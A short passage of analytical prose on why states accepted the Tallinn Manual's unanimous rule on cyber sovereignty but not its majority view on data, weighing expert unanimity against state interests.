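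Comparing rules within one manual avoids some of these problems, because the rules share a sponsor, a publication date and a training programme. States have mostly accepted the Tallinn rule on sovereignty, on which the experts were unanimous, but not the majority's view on data. The causes on Schmitt's list may explain why governments read the book, but not why they accepted one answer and rejected the other. The experts' unanimity probably made a difference, but governments' interests may have mattered as much. A state that expects to be hacked more often than it hacks others benefits from both a rule on sovereignty and protection for its data.
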